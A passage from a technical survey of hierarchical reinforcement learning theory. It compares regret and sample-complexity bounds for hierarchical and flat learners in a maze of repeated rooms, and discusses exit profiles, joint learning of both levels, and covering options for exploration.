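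The bound for repeated rooms is lower than this flat bound only if M²K is smaller than |S|. With nine kinds of 5 × 5 room, that requires more than 7,500 cells, or about 300 rooms. This comparison may understate the benefit of repetition, because the flat bound comes from a sharper analysis. If that analysis also worked for repeated rooms, the figures would be 16 for repeated rooms and 50 for the flat algorithm, and the threefold gain from having fewer states to learn would remain. Wen and colleagues did not prove such a bound.

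### Planning with exit profiles

Repetition can also save computation, since a program could solve one room and reuse the solution in all the others of its kind. But the best way through a room depends on the value of its exits, which depends on the rest of the maze. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) describes the dilemma between ignoring those values, which may lead the program to leave by the wrong exit, and storing them in full, which requires it to keep track of everything that comes after the room.

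Wen and colleagues solve each kind of room for several made-up sets of exit values, called exit profiles. One profile might make the east door valuable and the others worthless, and the best policy for that profile is an option for leaving by the east door. The program computes an option for each kind of room and profile, along with the chance of ending at each exit and the reward collected on the way. Then it plans over the exit states alone, choosing among these options.

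To count the work, they assume that the best route never returns to a state. Value iteration then needs no more sweeps than there are states. Flat planning takes on the order of

|S|² |A| M

operations, since there are up to |S| sweeps over |S||A| pairs, each with up to M possible outcomes. If the program uses at most X profiles for each kind, planning with exit profiles takes on the order of

K X M³ |A| + |E|² X M

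The first term is for building the options and the second is for choosing among them. With one profile per door, X is 4 in the maze. The flat figure is 725 million and the hierarchical figure is about 19 million, of which 3.5 million is for building the options.

Both figures are worst cases. The flat one allows for 2,500 sweeps, although 98 can be enough. Reusing rooms also saves computation under the more realistic count from the previous section, where the 360 door options took 324,000 evaluations to build and 25,000 to use. With nine kinds of room, the program needs only 24 door options and one for the goal, which take 22,500 evaluations to build. The total falls from about 349,000 to 47,500, compared with 980,000 for flat planning.

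Planning with exit profiles takes less computation than flat value iteration if the subproblems are small, fall into few kinds and have few exits, and if a few profiles are enough. The last condition is the most likely to fail. When every move works as intended, a policy always leaves a room by the same exit from a given starting cell. Wen and colleagues proved that one profile per exit is then enough for the program to find an optimal policy.

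When moves are unreliable, the learner may slip out through the wrong door, so a good policy has to weigh all the exits. The general remedy is to cover the range of possible exit values with a fine grid. Values in the maze lie between 0 and 1, so a grid with steps of 0.1 needs about 10^4 = 10,000 profiles for a room with four exits. Planning with these would take about 64 times as many operations as flat planning. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend such a grid only for subproblems with very few exits, such as three.

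Using fewer profiles leads to worse policies. Let Δ be the most that the program can lose in one subproblem because none of its options fits the true exit values. The resulting policy is at most Δ|E| worse than the best one, because a route that never returns to a state passes through at most |E| exit states and can lose up to Δ at each. For the grid with steps of 0.1, Δ can be as large as 0.2, so the bound on the loss is 72 in a maze where the maximum return is 1. The real loss should be far smaller, since a good route passes through about 20 rooms, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The learner also incurs this loss in every episode, which adds a term proportional to T to its regret.

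### Sharing knowledge without acting on two levels

The regret bound does not require the learner to use options. Wen and colleagues list the same bound for a learner that plans by ordinary value iteration over all 2,500 cells, which is a flat method with knowledge of which rooms are alike. Switching to exit profiles reduces the computation but can only raise the regret bound, by Δ|E| per episode. Jonsson and colleagues also point out that the algorithm behind the bound "does not learn a hierarchical policy".

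Wen and colleagues allow any division of the states into subproblems, so each cell could be its own subproblem. A cell has at most four neighbours, so M is 5. Cells differ only in which of their sides have walls, which gives at most 16 kinds, plus two for the cells next to the goal, where one move earns the reward. M√K is then at most about 21, compared with 87 for rooms. This division gives the smaller bound even though every subproblem ends as soon as the learner moves, which leaves nothing for a higher level to do.

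That division saves no computation, because it makes every cell an exit state, and planning with exit profiles then takes as long as flat planning. The number of exits affects the planning time but not the regret bound. In this theory, dividing a problem at its bottlenecks speeds up planning, and pooling data about places that work the same way reduces the experience needed to learn.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence* (Asadi, Talebi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a flat learner can benefit from pooling. Its modified version of UCRL combines data from all equivalent state-action pairs, then plans over the original states and actions. If the pairs fall into C classes, the regret bound drops by a factor of √(|S||A|/C). With nine kinds of room, the maze's 10,000 pairs fall into at most 900 classes, so the factor is at least 3.3. In a test with 50 pairs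 in six classes, regret was about 2.9 times lower than for the unmodified algorithm, as the formula predicts.

MAXQ, an older hierarchical method, fits the same pattern. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* reports that it was substantially faster than flat Q-learning when it used state abstraction, in which each subtask ignores the parts of the state that don't matter to it. For example, an option for leaving a room can ignore which room the agent is in.

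Acting on two levels can even be a disadvantage once learning is over. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) compares learners that must finish each subtask with learners that may choose a new one at each step. If a learner heading for the east door slips away from it and ends up near the north door, changing plans may be better, but a committed learner has to carry on. In a small grid world, a policy trained to finish its subtasks took 12 steps on average. The same policy took 11 when it could choose again at each step, and a policy trained to choose again at each step took 8. Liu and Jing still recommend commitment while the learner is collecting data, because it helps exploration. A two-level learner that chooses again at every step bases its action on the current state alone, just as a flat policy does.

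### What the learner has to know beforehand

The guarantee assumes that the learner knows how the maze divides into rooms and which rooms are of the same kind. In the paper's published NeurIPS 2020 reviews, one reviewer objected that real learners rarely get their subproblems ready-made. Another noted that nobody can be certain that the rooms of a real building match exactly. If one of the 64 interior rooms had a blocked east door, a learner that believed them all identical would pool their data, and the data from the other 63 could lead it to keep planning routes through the blocked door. Wen and colleagues ran no experiments. They expect most of their results to extend to rooms that are only similar, but they left this for later work.

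Because the regret is an average over the prior, a learner could do badly in a few unlikely mazes without raising the average much. Jonsson and colleagues conclude that the bound cannot give the kind of guarantee used elsewhere in this literature, which holds for each problem with high probability. Their own algorithm for learning both levels has such a guarantee, but it requires all subproblems to work the same way. They list handling several kinds of subproblem as an open question.

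Sometimes a designer does know where a problem repeats. *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Salvat Niell et al., 2023) presents an algorithm for a clinical trial that aims to help adolescents take their medication in the 14 weeks after a stem cell transplant. The program decides each day whether to send the patient a motivational message, and each week whether to suggest a game for patient and parent to play together. Each week poses much the same seven-day problem, so the program can learn across weeks and across families. The regret bound grows with the square root of the total number of weeks across all families. Based on medical knowledge, the higher level uses the approximation that each week's choice has no effect on later weeks.

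Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2022), in *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, also took the equivalence between regions as given. Li and colleagues describe this work as applying Wen and colleagues' framework to problems in which the Bellman equation becomes linear. The learner shares subtasks between equivalent regions but does not divide its policy among them. It chooses the best action using its value estimates, so it can still reach the best policy overall.

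### Finding the matching rooms from data

A learner without this knowledge has to discover both the rooms and which of them match. In *Hierarchical Representation Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, Steccanella, Totaro and Jonsson (2021) address the first problem by training a neural network on recorded trajectories to assign each state to one of a fixed number of regions. The training favours assignments in which successive states usually share a region, all regions are about equally common, and each state is assigned to one region with high probability. The method found useful regions even when the states were images. But it creates a separate option for every pair of neighbouring regions and does not check whether two regions are alike, so in the maze it would have to learn 360 door options instead of 24.

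Asadi and colleagues addressed the second part. Their program merges state-action pairs into classes when the recorded outcomes are too similar to tell apart. It did much better than the flat algorithm without merging in problems where every policy keeps visiting every state. It did slightly worse in a grid of four rooms with 49 states, which they attributed to inaccurate classes. They proved that the program finds the right classes once it has tried every pair often enough. For a maze with 2,500 cells, their formula requires roughly 56,000 tries of each pair even if the classes are easy to distinguish, and by then a flat learner would already have an excellent map of the maze.

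That is a condition under which one particular method is sure to succeed, and a better method might need far less data. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a lower bound for a related problem. The learner sees one of n observations, such as camera images, but what happens next depends on a much smaller set of hidden states, and it doesn't know which observations belong to which state. On some problems of this type, the regret of any learner over T steps is at least on the order of

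√(|A| T) + n

The first term covers learning what the actions do. The second covers working out the grouping, and because it does not grow with T, it matters little in a long run. Matching rooms differs slightly from this problem because two identical rooms lead to different places. Still, a learner cannot know that a room matches the others before seeing any of it, so it would have to look into all 100 rooms, or at least all those on its way to the goal.

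## Learning both levels at once

A learner that knows how the maze divides into rooms may still start without any options. It must then learn how to reach each door from inside a room and, at the same time, which doors lead to the goal. Many practical hierarchical systems learn this way. This case is the hardest to analyse, because the result of choosing a door depends on how well the learner can currently reach it.

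### A moving target

When both levels learn at once, the high-level problem is non-stationary, meaning that its probabilities change while the learner is still estimating them. Suppose the high-level policy chooses the east door as a subgoal. Early in training, the low-level policy reaches that door within ten steps only 5% of the time, and later it always does. A learner that averages 100 early attempts with 100 late ones estimates the chance at about 52%, when it is now 100%. Ready-made options can't cause this problem, because they are fixed and work equally well throughout training.

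The early failures can also do lasting damage. If the high-level policy stops choosing the east door as a subgoal because attempts to reach it usually fail, the low-level policy gets no more practice at reaching it, and the high-level policy's estimate of that subgoal's value stays low.

The low level has a similar problem. *S3* (2026), which proposes a way to choose more reliable subgoals, notes that the low-level learner must cope with subgoals that change as the high-level policy learns. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the low level's dependence on the high-level policy as an equation. The low-level learner's state includes its current subgoal, and the high-level policy determines the next one.

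The simplest remedy is to learn the parts separately. Klissarov and colleagues report that learners starting from scratch commonly begin with a phase in which the high level picks options uniformly at random, so that every option gets practice. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a low-level controller that requires no learning, so the high-level transition probabilities stay fixed throughout training. However, someone has to design the controller first. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) trains all the parts together but limits how much each option's policy depends on the high-level policy and on the other options.

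Another remedy is to relabel past attempts. If the learner's goal was the east door but it reached the north door, it stores the attempt with the north door as the goal. Every stored attempt then looks like a success. *S3* explains that the high-level policy can learn from these attempts as if the low-level policy had never changed.

### A lower bound from two smaller problems

Robert and colleagues asked how many episodes a goal-conditioned learner needs if it has to learn both levels. They split the task into two smaller problems. In the high-level problem, the states are the S_h rooms, the actions are the A_h subgoals, and an episode lasts H_h decisions. In the low-level problem, the learner must know which of A primitive actions to take in each of S_l cells for each of the A_h subgoals, and an attempt lasts H_l steps. They applied Dann and Brunskill's lower bound to both problems. They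 concluded that in the worst case any such learner needs at least on the order of

max( S_l A_h A H_l² / ε² , S_h A_h H_h² / ε² )

episodes. With four doors per room, the low-level term for the maze is 25 × 4 × 4 × 10² = 40,000/ε², and the high-level term is 100 × 4 × 20² = 160,000/ε². The bound is the larger of the two, 160,000/ε². The flat bound is 4 × 10⁸/ε², or 2,500 times higher.

Since only the larger term counts, Robert and colleagues advise dividing the states and the horizon as evenly as possible between the levels. They also recommend a small set of subgoals, because A_h appears in both terms. If the maze grows but its rooms stay the same size, the low-level term is larger up to a grid of 7 × 7 rooms. From 8 × 8 rooms on, the high-level term is larger, and the flat bound stays 2,500 times higher as the maze grows.

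A poor split does not improve the bound. If the only subgoal is the final goal and the low-level policy sees the whole state, the low-level term is the same as the flat bound.

The ratio of 2,500 compares two lower bounds. It would measure a real saving only if some hierarchical learner could get close to its own bound, and Robert and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether any algorithm can.

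### Mazes and a taxi

They also built a learner, Stationary Hierarchical Q-learning, with separate value tables for the two levels. To keep the high-level problem steady, it updates the high-level table only when the low-level policy has reached its subgoal. As a result, a door that the learner reaches one time in ten can look as good as one that it always reaches. The high-level rewards still change during training, since the learner is penalized for every step and gets faster at crossing rooms.

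Robert and colleagues tested the hierarchical learner against ordinary Q-learning in mazes of 4 to 1,024 identical rooms. Each move worked as intended with probability 4/5 and was random otherwise. They ran ten repetitions with different random seeds. The hierarchy made little difference with 4 or 16 rooms but helped a great deal in the larger mazes. When they mixed four room layouts with different obstacles, Q-learning hardly changed, while the hierarchical learner slowed down, mostly in small mazes. This fits the theory, since more layouts make only the low-level problem harder.

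Their other test was Taxi, a standard problem in which a cab on a 5 × 5 grid must collect a passenger and deliver them to one of four stations. The flat problem has 404 states, six actions and a horizon of 200 steps. In the hierarchy, the high level has 20 states and chooses twice from eight subgoals, once for the pick-up and once for the drop-off. The low level has 100 steps to carry out each choice. After the researchers tuned both algorithms, the hierarchical learner improved much faster than Q-learning.

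The theory seemed to predict only a small improvement because the calculation counted the eight subgoals twice. The figure of 200 low-level states already combines 25 locations with eight subgoals, so multiplying by eight again gives a bound of 96 million/ε², almost the same as the flat bound of 97 million/ε². Counting the subgoals once gives 12 million/ε², which fits the faster learning better.

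Both tests used Q-learning as the only flat baseline, and it is far from the best flat method for finding distant goals. The experiments show that the hierarchy can improve Q-learning, but not that it can beat a flat learner that explores systematically.

### Errors that cancel

The proof of the lower bound has a weak point. Write V(l, h) for the value of low-level policy l combined with high-level policy h, and mark the best policies with a star. The learner's shortfall splits into two parts:

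V(l\*, h\*) − V(l, h) = [V(l\*, h\*) − V(l\*, h)] + [V(l\*, h) − V(l, h)]

The first bracket is the loss from choosing the wrong subgoals, and the second is the loss from pursuing them badly. Robert and colleagues calculated how many episodes it takes to bring each bracket down to ε/2. By the triangle inequality, the total loss is then at most ε, so the policy is accurate. A lower bound requires proof that no learner can be accurate without making both brackets that small.

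In the maze, the two errors can cancel. Suppose the high-level policy selects the west door by mistake, and the low-level policy has west and east swapped. The learner leaves by the east door, which is the correct one, and reaches the goal. Its total shortfall is zero, although the first bracket is 1 and the second is −1.

The argument fails for the mixed-up learner because pursuing subgoals better can lower its overall value. If that could never happen, whatever subgoals the high-level policy chose, neither bracket could be negative, so neither could exceed ε when the total was at most ε.

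The same difficulty arises when Robert and colleagues translate between the maze and the high-level problem, which have different rewards. They show that the loss in the maze is at most the loss in the high-level problem. For a lower bound, they would need to show that a small loss in the maze implies a small loss in the high-level problem. The theorem may still be true, but the proof appears to count the episodes needed for one way of becoming accurate, and other learners need not follow it. They list a more careful treatment of how the levels interact as an open question.

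### Taking turns

To obtain an upper bound on regret, Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, designed an algorithm that avoids non-stationarity by training the two levels in turn. The low-level policies stay fixed while the high level learns, then the high-level policy stays fixed while the options learn. Each phase has twice as many episodes as the last. Their earlier method learned the options once and then fixed them, but its regret grows with K^(2/3) over K episodes, instead of √K.

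Taking turns has its own problem, since each level adapts to a partner that still makes mistakes. To control this, Drappo and colleagues assume that the best way to carry out each subtask on its own is also part of a best policy for the whole task. The regret is then at most on the order of

C_L H √(S O K d) + C_H H_O √(O S A K H_O)

Here O is the number of options, d is the average number of decisions per episode, and H_O is the longest an option can last. The first term is for the high level and the second for the low level.

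If C_L and C_H were both 1, the maze with four door options would have a regret bound of about a third of the flat lower bound that Drappo and colleagues use for comparison. But C_L and C_H measure how much less often the learner visits a state than the best policy does, and they can be very large. If C_L is above about three, the bound is no longer better than the flat one. If moves always work as intended and the learner never visits a cell on the best route, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Drappo and colleagues do not know whether these coefficients reflect a real difficulty or a weakness of their analysis.

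### Planning with the chance of success

Drappo and colleagues (2025) remove these coefficients by adding the assumptions that reward is sparse and that the learner knows how the maze divides into rooms, which rooms are alike and which room lies behind each door.

The low-level learner earns 1 for reaching its subgoal in time and 0 otherwise, so the value of its policy equals its probability of success. The high level already has a map of where each door leads, so this probability is what it needs to plan. In every episode, the learner computes an optimistic estimate of its chance of reaching each door, plans the most promising route through the rooms, and follows it. If it misses a subgoal, it stops collecting data for that episode. Optimism prevents the trap described at the start of this section, because an untried door gets a high estimate and the learner keeps trying to reach it until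 it has enough evidence to judge it.

For K episodes, the regret is at most on the order of

√(A A_h S_l H_l H_h K) + Δ

where S_l is the size of the largest room, including exits, and A_h counts the subgoals of each kind of room separately. The maze has nine kinds of room if its doors line up, with 25 subgoals between them and up to 29 states each. The main term is then about 760√K. The paper compares this with a flat lower bound of √(H A S K), or about 1,400√K, and concludes that the hierarchy can beat any flat method on problems with enough repetition.

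This flat lower bound is too high. It adapts a bound of H√(SAK) for problems that can give a reward of 1 on every step. Limiting the total reward to 1 divides that bound by H, so it becomes √(SAK), or 100√K in the maze. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* gives a flat algorithm that achieves this bound, up to logarithmic factors, plus a fixed amount of initial regret. Over enough episodes, its guarantee is better than the hierarchical one.

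The bound also includes a term Δ, which is twice the probability that even the best low-level policy misses a subgoal, added up over every subgoal the learner attempts. If that policy misses each of an episode's 19 subgoals 1% of the time, Δ increases by 0.38 per episode. Drappo and colleagues call Δ negligible, but if the best low-level policy can fail, Δ grows in proportion to K and eventually exceeds the flat bound, which grows with √K.

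Their experiments used a row of rooms with a low-level horizon of 20 steps. The low level learned with Q-UCB, a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the flat baseline ran the same algorithm on the whole problem. The hierarchical and flat learners did about equally well with only one room before the goal room. With more than four rooms, the flat learner never found the goal in the time allowed. Adding more kinds of room slowed the hierarchical learner, as the theory predicts.

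### One set of counts for every room

The strongest result so far is by Jonsson and colleagues, who assume that all subproblems have the same dynamics. An action has the same effect in a given cell of every room, and subproblems differ only in which door earns the local reward. The learner is also given the maze position of each cell in each room and where each door leads. It therefore has to learn about only 25 × 4 = 100 cell-action pairs, however many rooms there are.

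Their algorithm, HBPI-UCRL, keeps a single table of how often each action in each cell led to each next cell. An episode goes as follows:

1. For each door, the learner computes an optimistic policy from the table. It also adds up its uncertainty over the steps of a typical crossing.
2. From the same table, it works out where each of these policies is likely to end after H_l steps. These are the high-level probabilities.
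3. It gives each high-level choice a margin of error based on the uncertainty of the crossing, then plans an optimistic route through the rooms.
4. It follows the plan for a whole episode, adds every step to the table, and stops learning once the uncertainty along the planned route is small enough.

The high-level learner never has to estimate probabilities from its own past choices. When the policy for the east door changes, the learner recalculates the new policy's chance of success from the table, so the estimate stays current. The low-level data remain valid because they describe cells and actions, which do not change.

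With general rewards, HBPI-UCRL needs at most on the order of S_l A H_h⁴ H_l⁶/ε² episodes, provided that δ is small. The flat algorithm BPI-UCRL has a bound of S_h S_l A H_h⁴ H_l⁴/ε². The hierarchical bound is lower only if H_l² is less than S_h. In the maze both are 100, so it is a tie. With sparse rewards the hierarchical bound falls to

S_l A H_h² H_l² / ε²

which is smaller than the flat one by a factor of S_h, the number of rooms. In the maze, it is 4 × 10⁶/ε² compared with 4 × 10⁸/ε².

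Jonsson and colleagues also converted the 2025 regret bound into a number of episodes. The result depends less strongly on the horizon but grows with 1/δ². For the maze with four subgoals and ε = 0.1, it is 800 million episodes if δ is 0.1 and 80 billion if δ is 0.01. The bound for HBPI-UCRL is about 400 million, ignoring logarithmic factors, and hardly depends on δ because the algorithm stops when its data are good enough instead of running for a number of episodes set in advance.

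### When better subtasks do not mean a better plan

The guarantee needs two more conditions, which tie the quality of a low-level policy to its effect on the high level. Take a policy for some subtask whose local reward falls short of the best by x. Jonsson and colleagues require that:

- the probabilities of where it ends differ from those of the best policy by at most 2x in total
- the real reward it collects on the way differs by at most x.

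If the learner reaches the east door 90% of the time and the best policy always reaches it, x is 0.1. The learner's probability is 0.1 lower at the east door and 0.1 higher across the other cells combined, for a total difference of 0.2, so the first condition holds.

The conditions fail in three examples. In the first, a subtask has two exits with local rewards of 1 and 0.99. A policy that uses the wrong exit loses only 0.01 but always ends up in a different place, perhaps on the wrong side of the maze. In the second, even the best policy sometimes fails to reach the exit. A policy that does nearly as well might go somewhere else whenever the exit is out of reach, which barely reduces its local reward but changes where it ends up. In the third, the real task gives rewards along the way that the local reward leaves out, so two equally good policies for the subtask can collect different amounts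 of real reward.

In such cases, the low-level learner can be nearly perfect by its own measure while the high-level plan stays wrong. There may also be no single correct high-level value to learn, because equally good policies for a subtask can lead to different results. Jonsson and colleagues write that earlier work on learning both levels ignored these problems.

The maze satisfies the conditions if every move works as intended, because the learner can then always reach any door in ten steps. If moves are slippery and the best policy sometimes runs out of time, the second example applies. In every case known to satisfy the conditions, the best policy for each subtask always ends in one particular state. Jonsson and colleagues leave open whether hierarchical learning is efficient only for subtasks of this kind or also under broader conditions.

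### From 4 rooms to 324

The experiments compared HBPI-UCRL with the flat algorithm BPI-UCRL in mazes made of 3 × 3-cell rooms, ranging from a 2 × 2 to an 18 × 18 grid of rooms. Moves always succeeded, each episode started in a random cell of the first room, and the experiments used three random seeds. The number of episodes HBPI-UCRL ran before stopping grew with the square root of the number of rooms, while for BPI-UCRL it grew at least in proportion to the number of rooms. BPI-UCRL became too slow to run at 11 × 11 rooms, so its results beyond 10 × 10 are estimated from the smaller mazes.

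Even in the smallest mazes, the hierarchical algorithm settled on a good policy in fewer episodes than the flat one, but it took longer to confirm that the policy was good, so the flat algorithm stopped first. In a 5 × 5 grid, the flat algorithm explored every room evenly, while the hierarchical one explored the first room thoroughly and then headed more or less directly for the goal.

The experiments depart from the theory in several ways. Jonsson and colleagues removed the constants from the hierarchical algorithm's margins of error, simplified the margins of both algorithms, and set ε to 1. If the total reward is at most 1, every policy is within 1 of the best, so the guarantee is empty at this setting. They argue that setting ε to 1 is enough here because a policy in this maze either reaches the goal or does not. To save time, they updated the flat learner's policy every 20 episodes and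 the hierarchical learner's every 100.

In another test, one move in ten had a random effect, so the two conditions might not hold, but the hierarchical algorithm still scaled sublinearly with the number of rooms. The flat program could not handle mazes with treasures because it kept a count for every combination of state, action and next state, and just four rooms produced over 300 million combinations. This limit is partly due to the implementation, since each action has few possible results and a table of only those would be far smaller.

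### An upper bound below a lower bound

The 2023 lower bound grows with the number of rooms but the 2026 upper bound does not, so in a large enough maze HBPI-UCRL needs fewer episodes than the lower bound for any hierarchical learner. In the 10 × 10 maze, the lower bound is still the smaller of the two, at 160,000/ε² compared with 4 million/ε². If the maze grows while the horizon stays at 200, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound above 2,500 rooms, ignoring constants.

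Jonsson and colleagues attribute this to different assumptions. They believe the term S_h A_h H_h²/ε² applies only to a learner that has to sample the high-level transitions and rewards, whereas theirs calculates them from what it knows about cells and actions. They also point out that the low-level term has an extra factor for the number of subgoals because Robert and colleagues did not assume that subproblems work alike.

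Dann and Brunskill's coin-toss problem shows why this matters. At the high level, each coin would represent the chance of reaching a particular door in a particular room. If rooms can differ, the maze's 100 rooms with 4 doors each give 400 coins. If all rooms work alike, an attempt to reach a door in one room is evidence about all the others.

Drappo and colleagues (2025) had already said that the 2023 bound does not apply to their setting, which assumes sparse rewards and knowledge of where each door leads. They argue that even without that knowledge, one success at each subgoal would be enough to learn where the doors lead. In the maze, that takes about 400 successes, while the high-level term is 16 million episodes at ε = 0.1.

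The gap in the 2023 proof is another possible reason for the conflict. But the difference in assumptions is enough to explain it, and both results can be true.

### Which flat learner?

Jonsson and colleagues write that their sparse-reward result provides "theoretical justification for the empirical success of HRL". The result shows that two levels can learn together efficiently, but whether it explains why hierarchical methods beat flat ones depends on the flat method chosen for comparison. They note that the best flat algorithms use sharper estimates of uncertainty than BPI-UCRL does.

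The leading term of the horizon-free flat bound is SA/ε², which is 10⁴/ε² in the maze, 400 times smaller than the hierarchical bound. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the last logarithm of H while keeping this term, but its method needs a huge number of initial samples. The table gives each formula for the maze with ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

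| Result | Source | Episodes, in order of magnitude | In the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat upper bound, BPI-UCRL | Jonsson and colleagues | S A H²/ε² | 40 billion |
| Hierarchical upper bound, HBPI-UCRL | Jonsson and colleagues | S_l A H_h² H_l²/ε² | 400 million |
| Flat upper bound, logarithmic in H | *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 251 million |
| Flat upper bound, free of H | Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 10³⁰ |
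| Flat lower bound, sparse reward | Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² | 1 million |

Almost all of the flat bound of 251 million comes from the burn-in term, S²A/ε, which matters less as the required accuracy increases. At ε = 0.01, the flat bound is 2.6 billion and the hierarchical bound is 40 billion. For a rougher policy, with ε above about 0.16, the hierarchical bound is lower.

The comparison also depends on the size of the maze. The number of episodes the flat method needs initially grows with the square of the number of rooms, while the hierarchical bound grows only in proportion to the number of rooms, since a larger square maze also needs more decisions. At ε = 0.1, the hierarchical bound becomes lower at about 160 rooms. Based on the experiments, Jonsson and colleagues also suggest that a better analysis could reduce their bound to S_l A H_h H_l/ε², which would be 2 million episodes in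 the maze. If proved, this bound would be far better than any of the flat ones in the table at this accuracy.

The proofs also give different constant factors, about 4.7 million for HBPI-UCRL and 576 for BPI-UCRL. With these included, when δ is tiny, as the short formulas require, the hierarchical bound is lower only in mazes with more than 8,100 rooms. At an ordinary δ of 0.1, a second term dominates, and its extra factor of the number of states favours the hierarchy. With all terms and constants included, both bounds are roughly 10¹⁸ episodes in the maze, whereas a flat learner that systematically tries every move would have the full map after 10,000 episodes.

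Comparing two upper bounds cannot settle which method is faster, because the smaller one may just come from a tighter analysis. Proving that hierarchy beats every flat method would require an upper bound for the hierarchical method that is below a lower bound for all flat methods, given the same problems and prior knowledge.

The main difficulty with this comparison is that HBPI-UCRL is given the fact that all rooms work alike, and BPI-UCRL is not. A flat learner given that fact could keep the same table of 100 cell-action pairs and plan over all 2,500 cells. The proof for BPI-UCRL then appears to give a bound of S_l A H²/ε², the same as for the hierarchy, without requiring the two conditions on subtasks or ruling out the best overall policy. The factor of S_h would then come from sharing data between rooms, as it does for the flat learners that pool data in the previous section.

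The sparse-reward bound for HBPI-UCRL falls below the general flat lower bound when there are more rooms than H², which is 40,000 for a horizon of 200. This never happens in a square maze of 5 × 5 rooms, because H² grows with the number of rooms. It could happen in a building whose corridors keep branching, where 20 decisions can lead to more than a million rooms. But the flat lower bound comes from hard problems with a separate coin for every cell, so their rooms do not work alike. The bound would not apply to a flat learner that knew the rooms were alike either.

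## Exploring without reward: options that shorten a random walk

Many practical learners explore more crudely than the algorithms in the previous section, using a rule called ε-greedy. At each step they pick a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. Until the first reward arrives, the estimates are usually all equal, so the learner breaks ties at random and wanders.

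A learner that moves at random in the maze is as likely to step away from the far corner as towards it, and it must get 98 cells closer within 200 moves to reach the goal. Even with all the inner walls removed, its chance of doing so in one episode is below one in a hundred billion.

Ready-made door options help a lot, but even perfect options do not make random choice a good way to explore. A learner that chooses at random among the options in its room has to make 18 good choices in a row and then pick the option for the goal cell. With 20 decisions per episode, its chance of reaching the goal in an episode is about one in 660,000. A systematic flat learner needs at most 10,000 episodes to map the maze.

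### Cover time

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, proposed measuring a problem's difficulty by its cover time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state from the worst starting state. If the learner loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, a random policy loses on average at most as many points as the cover time, wherever the goal is.

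Cover time is also a common measure outside machine learning, for example in models of immune cells chasing pathogens. A learner looking for one goal does not need to visit everything, but *Cover times of random searches* (2015) found that, for the random searches it studied, the strategy with the shortest cover time was also the fastest at finding a single target. Even-Dar and Mansour showed in 2003 that the exploring policy's cover time gives a bound on how much experience Q-learning needs, according to *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020).

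Cover time is hard to calculate in general, but there is a bound. Draw the problem as a graph, with a dot for each state and a line, or edge, between any two states that a single action connects. Imagine that some states are hot and others cold, and that heat spreads along the edges. Most differences in temperature fade quickly. The difference that lasts longest is between parts of the graph with poor connections to each other, such as two halves of a building joined by one door. The rate at which it fades is λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which records which states are neighbours. For n states, the cover time is at most about

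n² ln n / λ₂

when n is large. A graph with a severe bottleneck has a small λ₂, which makes the bound large.

### Linking the two furthest states

An option that starts in one particular state and ends in another acts like a new edge in the graph. Jinnai and colleagues call this kind of option a point option and look for the edges that raise λ₂ the most. Finding the best set of edges is NP-hard, so their algorithm adds them greedily. It computes the eigenvector for λ₂, which gives every state a number. In the heat picture, these numbers are the temperatures in the longest-lasting pattern. The algorithm creates two options between the hottest and coldest states, one in each direction, each following the shortest path. It then adds this edge to the graph, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats until it has enough options, which they call covering options. The method needs no reward, so it can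 run before the learner has found any.

The paper's abstract says its option provably reduces the cover time, the expected number of steps to visit every state, but the theorem proves only that an upper bound on the cover time falls. Adding edges to a graph can increase its cover time, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem also fails when two patterns of heat tie for the slowest to fade. In an empty square grid, a left-right difference in heat fades exactly as slowly as a top-bottom difference, so the first option cannot improve the bound, although the second can.

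### A corridor of 21 states

Suppose 21 states lie in a row and the learner starts at one end. A random walk takes 20² = 400 steps on average to reach the other end, and by then it has visited every state. λ₂ is about 0.012 and the bound is about 109,000 steps, far above the actual average of 400.

The hottest and coldest states are the two ends, so the algorithm links them and turns the corridor into a loop. A random walk then visits all 21 states in 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 decisions on average. The link also raises λ₂ to 0.044, which lowers the bound to about 30,000.

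But each use of the option takes 20 steps in the environment. The walk uses the option about 13 times on average before it has stopped in every state, which brings the total to about 460 steps. Measured in environment steps, the option makes exploration slightly slower.

The average drops to about 38 steps if the learner can detect the goal while the option is running. The option passes through every state of the corridor, so one use is enough to find a goal anywhere in it. But whoever built the option had to know the way from one end to the other, and so had already seen every state.

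A learner without options that always heads for the nearest untried action reaches the far end in at most 58 steps. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that more careful exploration methods will surely be faster than a fixed random policy. Jinnai and colleagues make the same assumption and treat the random walk as a worst case.

Badly placed options can make exploration much worse. If options linked every pair of the corridor's first 14 states, a random walk from that end would take about 1,300 decisions to reach the far end, because it would keep jumping among those 14 states.

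### Experiments with covering options

Jinnai and colleagues tested covering options on six small problems: an open 9 × 9 grid, a grid with four rooms, a larger maze, Taxi, the Towers of Hanoi and a race track. In the four-room grid, eight covering options cut the expected cover time from 1,095 to 672. An option counts as a single edge in this calculation, however many steps it takes, so the true saving in steps is smaller, and there may be none.

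They then measured how fast Q-learning collected reward over 100 episodes, in three settings:

- In the first, the program received the complete graph in advance and had only to find the goal.
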